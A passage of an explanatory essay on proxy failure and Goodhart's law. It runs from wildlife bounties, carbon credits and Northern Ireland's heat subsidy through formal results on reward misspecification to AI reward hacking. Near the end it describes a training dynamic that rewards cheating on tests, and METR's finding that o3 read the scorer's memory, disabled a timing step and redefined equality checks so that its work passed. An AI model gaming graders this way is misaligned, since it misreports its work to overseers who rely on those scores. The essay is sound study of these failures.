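The data are much better for a bounty on feral pigs at Fort Benning, an army base in Georgia, because researchers from Auburn University were already counting the animals. From June 2007 the base paid hunters $25 for each pig's tail, and it raised the bounty to $40 in January 2008. Ditchkoff, Holtfreter and Williams (2017) report in *Effectiveness of a Bounty Program for Reducing Wild Pig Densities* that hunters had claimed bounties on 1,138 pigs by February. The programme cost $57,296, or about $50 per pig, including $16,346 for bait and $5,000 for traps.

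The researchers used automatic cameras to estimate the number of pigs in two areas of the base. In the southern area, density rose from 1.52 to 3.52 pigs per square kilometre between the first and last surveys. In the northern area, it rose from 1.58 to 1.95, a change small enough to be sampling error. The number of young pigs per adult female roughly tripled in both areas.

People often tell this as another cobra story, and some hunters may have cheated. Freakonomics sent a producer to the base, where almost everyone had heard rumours of hunters buying tails from pig farms. One meat processor said callers had asked for tails, and another said a friend with a pig farm had received offers. Piglets cost $5 to $10, so a $40 bounty left a profit of at least $30 without any hunting. Robert Holtfreter, who ran the counts, doubted some of the hunters' reports, including one of 30 pigs killed on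 a sandy hill where the army drove tanks. But a biologist at the base had no record of bought tails, and few people there thought the practice was widespread.

Bought tails could explain why the base paid for more pigs than it lost, but not why the cameras recorded more pigs in the woods. Ditchkoff and colleagues suggest that the pigs had more to eat. A severe drought was easing, the acorn crop was unusually large, and the base was feeding the pigs itself by giving hunters 40 tons of corn and 30 tons of canteen waste to use as bait. Hunters also preferred trophy animals. In the south, 45 percent of the pigs they killed were adult males, and killing those does little to slow a population's growth.

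The difference between the two areas fits the explanation about bait, which the base allowed in the south and banned in the north. But the south also had more bottomland forest, and its first count was unusually low, at a little over half the density found there in 2006, so some of the increase may have been a recovery. The number of young pigs also rose in the north, where there was no bait, so acorns and rain probably mattered too. The bounty at Fort Benning didn't reduce the pig population, but nobody seems to have found a hunter who bred pigs for it.

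### Credits for destroying a waste gas

Chemical companies have earned far more than any rat farmer by destroying something they could produce themselves. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, which traps thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a factory in a developing country could receive carbon credits for destroying the gas, each representing one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. Industrialised countries could count these credits towards their emissions targets.

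According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, destroying HFC-23 cost less than €1 per credit, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008. Nineteen projects earned more than 540 million credits, about a third of all those the CDM had issued.

Suppose a factory produces 10 tonnes of waste gas a year and has always released it into the air. It installs an incinerator and gets 10,000 credits for each tonne it destroys, or 100,000 credits in all. If a credit sells for €10 and costs €1 to earn, the annual profit is €900,000. The factory could run its process less efficiently, produce 30 tonnes and burn all of it, for a profit of €2.7 million.

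The factory releases no HFC-23 in either case, so an inspector at the chimney would find nothing wrong. The incinerator has prevented the release of 10 tonnes of HFC-23, equivalent to 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but the credits allow their buyers to emit 300,000 tonnes. The scheme has therefore added 200,000 tonnes to the world's emissions.

Lambert Schneider, a specialist in carbon markets, looked for this in data from the registered projects. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* found that HCFC-22 plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits than when they could. Plants could evidently control how much waste they made, and tended to make more when it was worth money.

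The pattern was clearer in Russia, where factories earned credits through Joint Implementation, a related part of the Kyoto Protocol. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, studied all the Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), another powerful greenhouse gas. All of them raised waste gas production to unprecedented levels once they could earn more credits by producing more waste. They could do this from 2011, when the three projects removed safeguards from their project documents, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*.

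Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) notes that at two or more of the plants, waste gas increased without a matching rise in production of the main product. That makes an innocent explanation, such as higher demand for the main product, less likely. The article adds that the credits for some waste gases could be worth more than the main product cost to make. A factory in that position could profit by running just for the waste.

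In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, Anja Kollmuss said that the researchers could not prove fraud, only that production rose just when the plants could gain from it. The timing is still strong evidence, because all three projects increased their output at the same time.

### Northern Ireland's payments for heat

Northern Ireland's government made a similar mistake with heating. In November 2012 it launched the Renewable Heat Incentive, which paid businesses to replace fossil-fuel heating with renewable sources such as boilers that burn wood pellets. The goal was to use less fossil fuel, and the proxy was the amount of renewable heat produced, in kilowatt-hours (kWh). Each boiler qualified for payments for 20 years. The meter counted heat that nobody needed the same way as heat that replaced an oil burner's.

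According to ITV's *RHI* (2020), the owner of a boiler of up to 100 kilowatts received 5.9p per kWh in 2012 and 6.4p by 2015, while the fuel cost 4.39p. Each kWh brought a profit of 1.51p at first and 2.01p later, even if the owner wasted the heat. A 99-kilowatt boiler running day and night would produce about 867,000 kWh a year and make its owner between £13,000 and £17,000 after paying for fuel.

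Owners had to recover the price of the boiler as well as the cost of fuel, so there was a reason to pay them more than the fuel cost. The mistake was to pay the same rate without limit. *The Report of the Independent Public Inquiry into the Non-domestic Renewable Heat* (Coghlin, O'Brien and MacLean, 2020) examines how this happened. The corresponding scheme in Great Britain paid a high rate for some boilers for the first 1,314 hours of use each year, or 15 percent of the year, and a lower rate after that. The high rate helped to pay for the boiler. If the lower rate doesn't cover the cost of fuel, an owner loses money on every unnecessary hour beyond the threshold.

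Northern Ireland copied much of the British scheme but left this part out. Its consultants had advised that no second rate was necessary, although their own spreadsheet flagged that the payment was higher than the fuel cost. Officials then assured an internal committee that the subsidy was lower than the fuel cost, in a document that included figures showing the opposite. They told the minister that only "useful heat" would qualify, but the regulations did not define the term.

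The consultants had based the payment on moderate use, which would give owners a return of about 12 percent on their investment. Coghlin and colleagues cite a later calculation, from September 2016, that a boiler running at half its maximum annual output would return 73 percent.

Few businesses joined at first. By mid-2015 word had spread that the scheme was profitable, and applications rose sharply. They surged before a two-rate system took effect for new applicants that November. The government closed the scheme to new applicants in February 2016. The auditor general estimated that the scheme would cost Northern Ireland's own budget about £140 million over five years. *Cash-for-ash report paints devastating picture of NICS failings* (Dunton, 2020) gives a total subsidy bill of £490 million.

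It is less clear how much heat people wasted. The inquiry's remit did not extend to judging individual boiler owners, and it found that corruption had not caused the scheme's failure. The Northern Ireland Audit Office's *Northern Ireland Non-Domestic Renewable Heat Incentive Scheme* (2022) reports that after the government cut and capped payments to existing members, the average monthly amount of eligible heat fell by about 36 percent between early 2017 and early 2021. People had presumably produced some of that heat only for the money. But some owners may have gone back to oil, and others may have stopped heating buildings they had good reason to heat, so the 36 percent does not measure waste.

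Under the two-rate system, the first rate is usually still above the cost of fuel, so owners gain by producing unnecessary heat up to the threshold. They can also install several oversized boilers and run each one only until the high rate ends, which is the same tactic as splitting scraps of paper. For example, one boiler that runs for 2,628 hours earns the high rate for half of its heat, while two boilers of the same size that run for 1,314 hours each earn it for all of their heat.

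### The baseline problem

Even if no agent cheats, a designer who pays for a reduction has to know the baseline, which is what would have happened without the payment. Suppose that birds deliver 1,000 pieces of litter a week from a park, and that street cleaners would have picked up 700 of them on their next round. The owner has paid for 1,000 pieces, but only 300 of them would otherwise have stayed in the park. The dispenser's sensor can count the deliveries, but no sensor can detect how many of those pieces the cleaners would have collected, because the birds removed them first.

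Let B be the tonnes a factory would have emitted without the scheme, and E the tonnes it emits under the scheme. The true reduction is B − E. Nobody can observe B, so the designer pays for B̂ − E, where B̂ is an estimate of B. The designer therefore pays for B̂ − B tonnes that the factory never cut.

An agent can profit from this by raising the estimate. Under the CDM, an HFC-23 plant's output between 2001 and 2004 helped determine how much it could later claim, and a study by the research institute Resources for the Future found that some plants had increased production in those years. Carbon Pulse reports that these plants received too many credits but others received too few, so the errors may have cancelled out overall. This weakens the claim that the CDM's HFC-23 credits greatly increased total emissions, but a plant still has an incentive to increase its output while its baseline is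 being measured.

An agent can also profit from an estimate that it did nothing to influence. Suppose a designer sets B̂ at 100 tonnes for each of two factories. Without the scheme, one would have emitted 60 tonnes and the other 140, so the estimate is right on average. The first factory can claim 40 credits without changing anything, while the second has to cut 40 tonnes before it earns any. If the scheme is voluntary, the first factory will join and the second may well stay out. If it does, the errors no longer cancel, because the designer pays only the factory whose estimate is too high.

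Joint Implementation seems to have paid for many emissions reductions that would have happened anyway. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, concluded that about three-quarters of its credits were unlikely to represent additional cuts. They estimated that using these credits may have made global emissions about 600 million tonnes higher than if countries had made the cuts at home. Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate* reports that many projects were already under way when their developers noticed they could earn credits. National governments, not an international body, regulated 97 percent of them.

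Some baselines are easier to estimate than others. Kollmuss and colleagues examined the six largest types of project in detail and found that only one, which destroyed nitrous oxide from nitric acid plants, had high environmental integrity overall.

Fort Benning also had a baseline problem, because hunters there already shot pigs for sport. *Wild Pig Management Case Study* (Ditchkoff and Mitchell, 2009) found that hunters reported an average of 939 pigs a year between 2000 and 2004, without any bounty. If they would have killed 939 of the 1,138 pigs anyway, the bounty produced 199 extra kills at about $288 each, nearly six times the official figure. Even 199 may be too high, because about a third of hunters never returned their report cards. If those hunters were as successful as the rest, the normal annual total was about 1,400, which is more than the base paid for. The comparison is rough,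 though, because the 1,138 kills cover only about nine months rather than a full year.

Counting live pigs instead of tails avoids the problem of bought tails, but the researchers had no similar land without a bounty for comparison. The bounty applied across the whole base, including both areas with cameras. They could show that the number of pigs rose during the bounty, but not whether it would have risen more or less without one.

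## When more pressure on a proxy does harm

Many flawed rewards work at first, as the rat bounty did until it became cheaper to breed rats than to hunt them. Light pressure on a proxy often helps because ordinary behaviour that raises the proxy usually serves the goal too. The things a crow normally does to fill a dispenser's box also tend to clean the ground, so a crow that tries a few things and repeats the one that earns the most will probably end up collecting litter. A crow or a training program that tries thousands is more likely to find an unusual way to fill the box without cleaning the ground.

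More pressure doesn't always do harm, though. It depends on why the proxy differs from the goal.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways pressure can break the link between a measure and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They note that these often occur together.

Suppose a city tries a dispenser at each of 50 sites for a week and keeps only the site that collected the most litter. That site is probably a good one, but it probably also had a lucky week, so its later results will tend to be worse. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect, known as regressional Goodhart, unavoidable because every inexact measure contains error, and choosing the highest score favours options whose error raised their score.

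Extremal Goodhart happens when pressure pushes the proxy outside the range in which people observed its relation to the goal. Sometimes the designer's rule was too simple. Most pieces of litter in a park might weigh about the same, so weight tracks the number of pieces fairly well until a bird brings a bottle full of water. In other cases the relation changes. The first 200 deposits a day might all come from the ground, but once the ground is clean, any further deposits have to come from the bins.

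In causal Goodhart, the designer's action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Wastl's crows in Vienna stayed away when many people were around. An owner still training such crows might notice that the park is cleanest on the days when the crows visit the machine most. Both happen when few people are around, because people drop litter and scare off crows. If the owner now attracts more crows with better food, visits go up, but people drop as much litter as before.

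Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with goals of their own. The crow that delivers pebbles for peanuts and the rat farmers of Hanoi are both examples. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cobra effects, because the designer's incentive gave the agent a reason to raise the measure. An agent can also exploit a measure without an incentive scheme like this. If a manufacturer knows that the city will buy whichever dispenser records the most deposits, it can set its sensor to count leaves.

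### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

The regressional case is the easiest to calculate. Let V be the amount of litter a site usually yields, compared with the average site, and let X be the effect of luck in the trial week. The city sees only the score U = V + X. Assume V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

V and X have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of a site's score. If a site scores u, the city should therefore expect its V to be u/2. For example, a site that scored 3 above average should turn out to be about 1.5 above average.

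If the variances differ, the expected value is

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X))

which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive in a slightly more general form. When the error has three times the variance of the true value, the expected value is a quarter of the score.

Selection still helps in all these cases because a higher score always means a higher expected value. On average, the top-scoring site of 50 will score about 3.2 and have a true value of about 1.6, while the top-scoring site of 1,000 will score about 4.6 and have a true value of about 2.3. The larger trial therefore gives the city a better site on average, although that site falls short of its score by about 2.3 instead of 1.6.

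### When the errors have heavy tails

This reassuring result depends on the kind of error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially, meaning that e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. Investment returns are a familiar example, whereas the normal distribution is light-tailed. If the true value is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely comes from one huge error.

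As a simple model of this, suppose a scale measures each site's true value exactly, except at one site in 1,000, where it jams and adds an enormous random amount. The table shows the average true value of the winning site, in standard deviations above the average site, for this scale and for the ordinary noise in the last example.

| Sites compared | Winner's true value, ordinary noise | Winner's true value, scale that jams |
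|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With 100 sites, there is a 90 percent chance that no scale jams and the best site wins. With 10,000 sites, about ten scales jam, and the site with the largest error wins. On average, that site is no better than one picked at random. A city that had tried the method on only 100 sites would have preferred the scale that jams.

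Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the same problem in language models. Developers often train a model to score highly with a reward predictor like Christiano and colleagues', now usually called a reward model, and penalise it for moving too far from the model they started with. They usually measure that distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over the new model's responses x, where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the new and old models give the response x. Developers hope that a model that stays close to its starting point won't give responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

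Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when the error is heavy-tailed. Some models then get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, though their true value is no higher. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³ for large x. The original model then gives a response with an error above 1,000,000 only once in 10¹⁸ attempts. A new model that gives such responses once in 100,000 attempts raises the average reward by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If the error followed a normal distribution with variance 1, raising its average by 10 would take a KL divergence of at least 50.

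When errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, the outcome is much better. The true value keeps rising as developers weaken the penalty, and rises without limit if it is unbounded. Kwa and colleagues therefore checked the tails of two open reward models by scoring thousands of random or model-written texts. The rewards looked roughly normal in most tests, and one result was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for texts with unusually high scores, but found none that would greatly raise the average reward at a small KL divergence. Giving the best one 1 percent of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13.

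Even light-tailed errors can mislead a search if they depend on the true value. A sensor might judge very good and very bad sites exactly but make large errors, in both directions, on middling ones. Its errors could have light tails and average zero at every level of quality, yet a search for extreme scores would mostly turn up middling sites, because only those have large errors. Kwa and colleagues give a similar example and think that errors in real reward models probably depend on the true value.

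The proof shows that the bad models exist when the tails are heavy, but not that training would find them. Which model a developer gets depends on how the training proceeds.

### What happens to the features a proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail without any random error if it measures only some of what the designer cares about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The person prefers more of every feature, but resources are limited, and each feature has a lowest possible level.

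They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every feature its objective omits will be at its minimum. If an omitted feature were any higher, the robot could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on a feature the objective includes, and raise its score.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best choice is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement, and no amount can fall below zero, those two rise to about 7.1 each, the other two drop to zero, and the total falls to about 14.1.

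Driving a feature to its minimum isn't always bad, since the feature might matter very little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. Roughly, if you keep changing the world in any one direction, you eventually reach a state that is impossible or worse than whatever standard you set. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any given level, as long as some omitted feature can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are one reason the condition might hold. Each further gain in revenue is worth less, or requires giving up more of something else, until the trade is no longer worth making.

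The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the result about omitted features but not compactness as the explanation of proxy failure. Neth's main example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative. The limit on resources is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The true value is x + y, but the proxy is x alone. To make x as large as possible, the optimiser has to reduce y to 0. Then 2^x = 19, so x and the true value are both about 4.25. The true value is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32.

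Whether optimising the proxy does harm depends on where the world starts. From (3, 3), the true value falls from 6 to 4.25. From (2, 2), it rises from 4 to 4.25, so optimising the proxy fully is slightly better than doing nothing. Stopping earlier can be better still, because the optimiser can first use spare resources to raise x to 4 while y stays at 2, which brings the true value up to 6. To gain the last quarter of a unit of happiness, it then has to give up both remaining units of beauty, and the true value falls back to 4.25.

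This example satisfies compactness, so Neth objects that the condition is too weak. It guarantees harm only if some omitted feature can fall low enough, and here beauty can't fall below zero. Neth also objects that the condition is too strong, because it rules out any measure of value with a lowest possible level. Replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks states the same way but keeps values between 0 and 1, breaks compactness, yet the proxy still leads to the same bad corner.

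Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every state with the highest possible true value, some omitted feature is above its minimum. When this holds, optimising the proxy can't lead to the best outcome. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and that any achievable state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the current state. When this holds, optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now. The starting point (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but the point (2, 2) doesn't satisfy it.

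Actual Balance fits the cases better than compactness, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem already shows that the omitted features end up at their minimum, and the condition adds that this would be worse than today. The condition is more useful as a question for a designer. Someone who rewards crows only for deposits, but also wants the park's bins left alone, could ask whether any number of deposits would make up for the crows emptying every bin onto the grass. If not, the reward is safe only while something else keeps the birds out of the bins.

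None of these results predicts how soon the harm will come. Neth stresses that they concern the long run, and that a proxy may help for some time first.

### How few proxies are completely safe

Skalse and colleagues, whose definition of an unhackable proxy came up earlier, prove that almost every proxy can do harm under enough pressure. If an agent can choose from all possible policies, including ones that act at random, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy as the true reward does. The only exception is a reward that gives every policy the same value, which is useless for training.

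The proof is short for agents that can base their choices on the past. If a proxy is unhackable, one policy must be best by both measures and another worst by both. The agent can toss a weighted coin at the start to decide which of the two to follow. For any third policy, one weighting of the coin will match its true value, and some weighting will match its proxy value. If these weightings differ, a coin weighted halfway between them beats the third policy on one measure and loses to it on the other, which would make the proxy hackable. The weightings must therefore be the same, so both measures rank all policies alike. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to agents that respond only to the current state. The result also holds when comparing only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy.

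Safe proxies exist when the agent has a limited number of options. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is safe if the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it. A proxy that counts only the attic is unsafe because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

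Even the safe version fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. If it instead cleans the attic every time and never cleans the kitchen, it scores 1 on both, so the proxy rises slightly while the true reward nearly halves.

This theorem relies on a definition that Skalse and colleagues call arguably too strict, and they point out that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A proxy counts as hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, however small the difference between them and however unlikely training is to lead from one to the other.

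### Why the true reward rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically how a proxy that is useful early in training can become harmful later. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. The possible points form a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction.

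If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, a step in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. This holds until the agent reaches a face of the solid. It can then only move along the face, and the direction that raises the proxy fastest may lower the true reward.

Suppose a crow has one hour a day to collect things for the dispenser. Each minute, it can collect either one piece of litter, which earns one peanut, or twigs, which earn two peanuts but remove no litter. The crow starts out idle and changes its routine in the direction that raises its peanuts fastest, adding two minutes of twigs for every minute of litter. The hour is full when it spends 20 minutes on litter and 40 on twigs, earning 100 peanuts and removing 20 pieces of litter. It can then earn more only by replacing litter with twigs, so it ends up earning 120 peanuts and removing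 no litter. The reward was equally flawed the whole time, but it did no harm while the crow had time to spare.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this pattern appears in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of states. They generated a true reward and a second reward at random, blended them to get proxies at different distances from the true one, and trained on each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments, and the drop was less likely when the proxy was close to the true reward. Designers don't choose rewards at random, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the pattern occurs in real systems. But it is evidence that heavy pressure on an imperfect proxy doesn't always backfire.

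### Proxies that work only in ordinary behaviour

Designers usually pick a proxy because it correlates with the goal in the behaviour they have seen. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward in the situations and actions that a base policy, which stands for ordinary behaviour, produces. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earned.

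Unlike simpler definitions, this one excludes cases where someone rewards an agent for the exact opposite of what they want. The true reward would fall, but few would call that hacking a proxy. The definition also allows the proxy to be very wrong about behaviour that the base policy never shows. If magpies have only ever found litter on the platform, deposits will correlate almost perfectly with litter, however the sensor would respond to a stick.

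One of their tests uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The goal is to shorten everyone's journeys, and the proxy is average speed. In normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars learned to block the ramps leading onto the motorway. Traffic on the motorway sped up, but drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

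The table gives the true reward in this and four other environments. Higher is better, and the scales differ from row to row. In the pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. In the simulator for diabetes patients, it gave more weight to the price of insulin than to health. In the gardening grid, a robot could raise the proxy by standing in a sprinkler, which made all the tomatoes look watered.

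| Environment | Base policy | After optimising the proxy | After training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | not tested |
| Gardening grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In every case the optimised policy did much worse than ordinary behaviour, although the proxy had correlated with the true reward beforehand. Laidlaw and colleagues chose environments where they expected hacking, several of them from earlier research on it, so the table can't show how common such failures are. But the results do show that a correlation in existing data is weak evidence that a measure is safe to optimise. One entry is missing because the researchers didn't train the language model on its true reward. A larger reward model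 stood in for that reward, and they found that a model could hack it too.

### Measuring the curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI made the first careful measurements of this rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

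They applied pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, called best-of-n, leaves the language model as it is, generates n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold scores closely followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Roughly, α reflects how much the model gains at first, and β how quickly the gains run out. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues worked out this formula from tests with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted what happened up to n = 60,000.

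Larger proxies and those trained on more data led to higher gold scores and less decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both. Krakovna and colleagues suggested that more capable agents might find more tricks. This experiment does not support that, but it compared only two sizes of model from the GPT-3 generation, and neither could do anything except write a response.

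The falling curves also rule out the simplest explanation, that the proxies were wrong only through independent normal noise. With such noise, the gold score would have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on the true value, so that responses with large errors in their favour tended to be bad. They also leave open the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

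*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. A simple quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula may not mean much.

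The most recent measurements concern how much data a given amount of pressure requires. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the improvement in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

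√min(log M, K)

This formula accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their results. More pressure brings more improvement until K reaches log M. Beyond that point, the data can't support any further gain, and extra pressure only risks making things worse.

More data does little to raise that limit, because the logarithm grows slowly. A developer who has 1,000 comparisons needs 1,000,000 to double log M, and the improvement then grows by only about 41 percent. Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit of this form in a simplified model, where the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed. In that model, no method of using the comparisons can beat the limit, so a better-designed reward model wouldn't help.

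### Does one mechanism explain every case?

The term "proxy failure" comes from *Dead Rats, Dopamine, Performance Metrics, and Peacock Tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), as Neth notes. John and colleagues argue that a single mechanism causes proxy failure in markets, brains and evolution, and they describe such failure as an inherent risk in any system with a goal.

Bounty hunters, simulated cars and language models all did some good, or at least no harm, until stronger pressure led them to behave in ways the designer had not considered. In each case, the easiest way to raise the measure eventually stopped serving the goal.

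Treating these failures as one mechanism helps in spotting the pattern, but it is much less useful for deciding what to fix. The models in this section break down for different reasons, so a fix for one may do nothing for another. A longer trial would reduce the role of luck in choosing a dispenser site, but it wouldn't stop a crow from delivering pebbles. A perfect sensor would reject the pebbles, but it wouldn't protect the bins if the owner never thought to include them in the reward.

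The extension to evolution raises a further difficulty, because evolution has no owner who can state the goal. The owner of a dispenser can say what the machine is for, so we can check whether the proxy has failed. If peahens choose mates by their tails, whether the tail has failed as a proxy depends on which goal a biologist attributes to the choice.

Proxies also fail less consistently than the popular version of Goodhart's law implies. If the noise in a proxy is independent and normally distributed, the true value doesn't fall, however hard one selects on the proxy. Most of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments also showed no fall. Skalse and colleagues cite tests by Pan and colleagues in which deliberately flawed rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues judged that developers who took some care had so far usually been able to avoid reward hacking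 in practice.

These figures don't give a general failure rate, because each depends on how the researchers chose their rewards and environments. They are compatible with an inherent risk, but not with a law that every measure fails under pressure. For a particular dispenser, it is more useful to know whether a substitute gets the birds more food than litter does, what the reward leaves out, and whether the birds still have time to spare.

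## How AI models exploit flawed rewards, and where the crow comparison stops

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Developers then train it further to make it useful, and much of this training is reinforcement learning. In place of the vending machine's sensor, there is usually a set of tests, an answer key or a grader model like the ones that accepted a colon as an answer.

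### Training on tests and graders

In GRPO, a common training method, the model answers the same question several times. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) used groups of 16 answers. Each answer gets a reward, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from it. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

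Suppose the task is to write a function, and an answer earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Three of the 16 answers contain a correct function. A fourth passes with just a list of the outputs that the tests check for. The average reward is 0.25, so training pushes the list up by 0.75, the same as the three correct functions, and pushes the other twelve answers down by 0.25.

Now suppose the task is too hard for the model, and the list is the only answer that passes. The average falls to about 0.06, and the list gets a push of about 0.94, more than any correct function got on the easier task. If all 16 answers fail, their scores all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from them. So if the model can't do a task honestly but can occasionally fool its tests, training on that task reinforces only cheating.

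Which exploit a model learns depends partly on luck. In Zhong's experiment, a small model rated its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and the rating served as the reward. Zhong ran this 60 times with the same starting model and prompts, in the same order, and every run ended up somewhat different. Some models claimed to have feelings. One learned to announce that its answer deserved "a full Band 10/10", because its ratings rewarded praise in place of quality. Zhong describes the work as a toy project, and a model that sets its own reward is an unusual case.

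### How METR caught o3 cheating

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found similar exploits in much more capable systems. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) concentrates on OpenAI's o3. On one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring software timed the program and compared its output with a correct answer. o3's program searched the scorer's memory for the correct answer and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also switched off a step that the timer relied on, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. On another task, o3 redefined the test for equality so that comparing its output with the correct answer would always come out true.

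The rate depended heavily on the task. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated in roughly 30 percent of runs, more than 43 times the HCAST rate. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that cheating was more common on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring program, which made the scorer easier to bypass and may also have given o3 the idea. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and o3 worked through different software, so the cause isn't certain.

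METR looked for cheating in two ways. On RE-Bench, staff inspected runs with suspiciously high scores. On HCAST, many tasks are scored only as pass or fail, so a second model read the transcripts and flagged possible cheating for staff to check. METR also tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both found the same two cases, the score check found one more, and the monitoring model found two more.

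Those numbers allow a rough estimate of how many cases both methods missed. The monitor caught two of the three cases that the score check found. If it catches two-thirds of all cases, the four it found imply a total of about six, one more than METR knew of. Five cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the total would be higher if both methods tend to miss subtle cheating. METR warns that its figures may be significant underestimates.

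o3 often had the information it needed to recognise what it was doing as cheating. After it had produced its plan for the graphics task, METR asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes.

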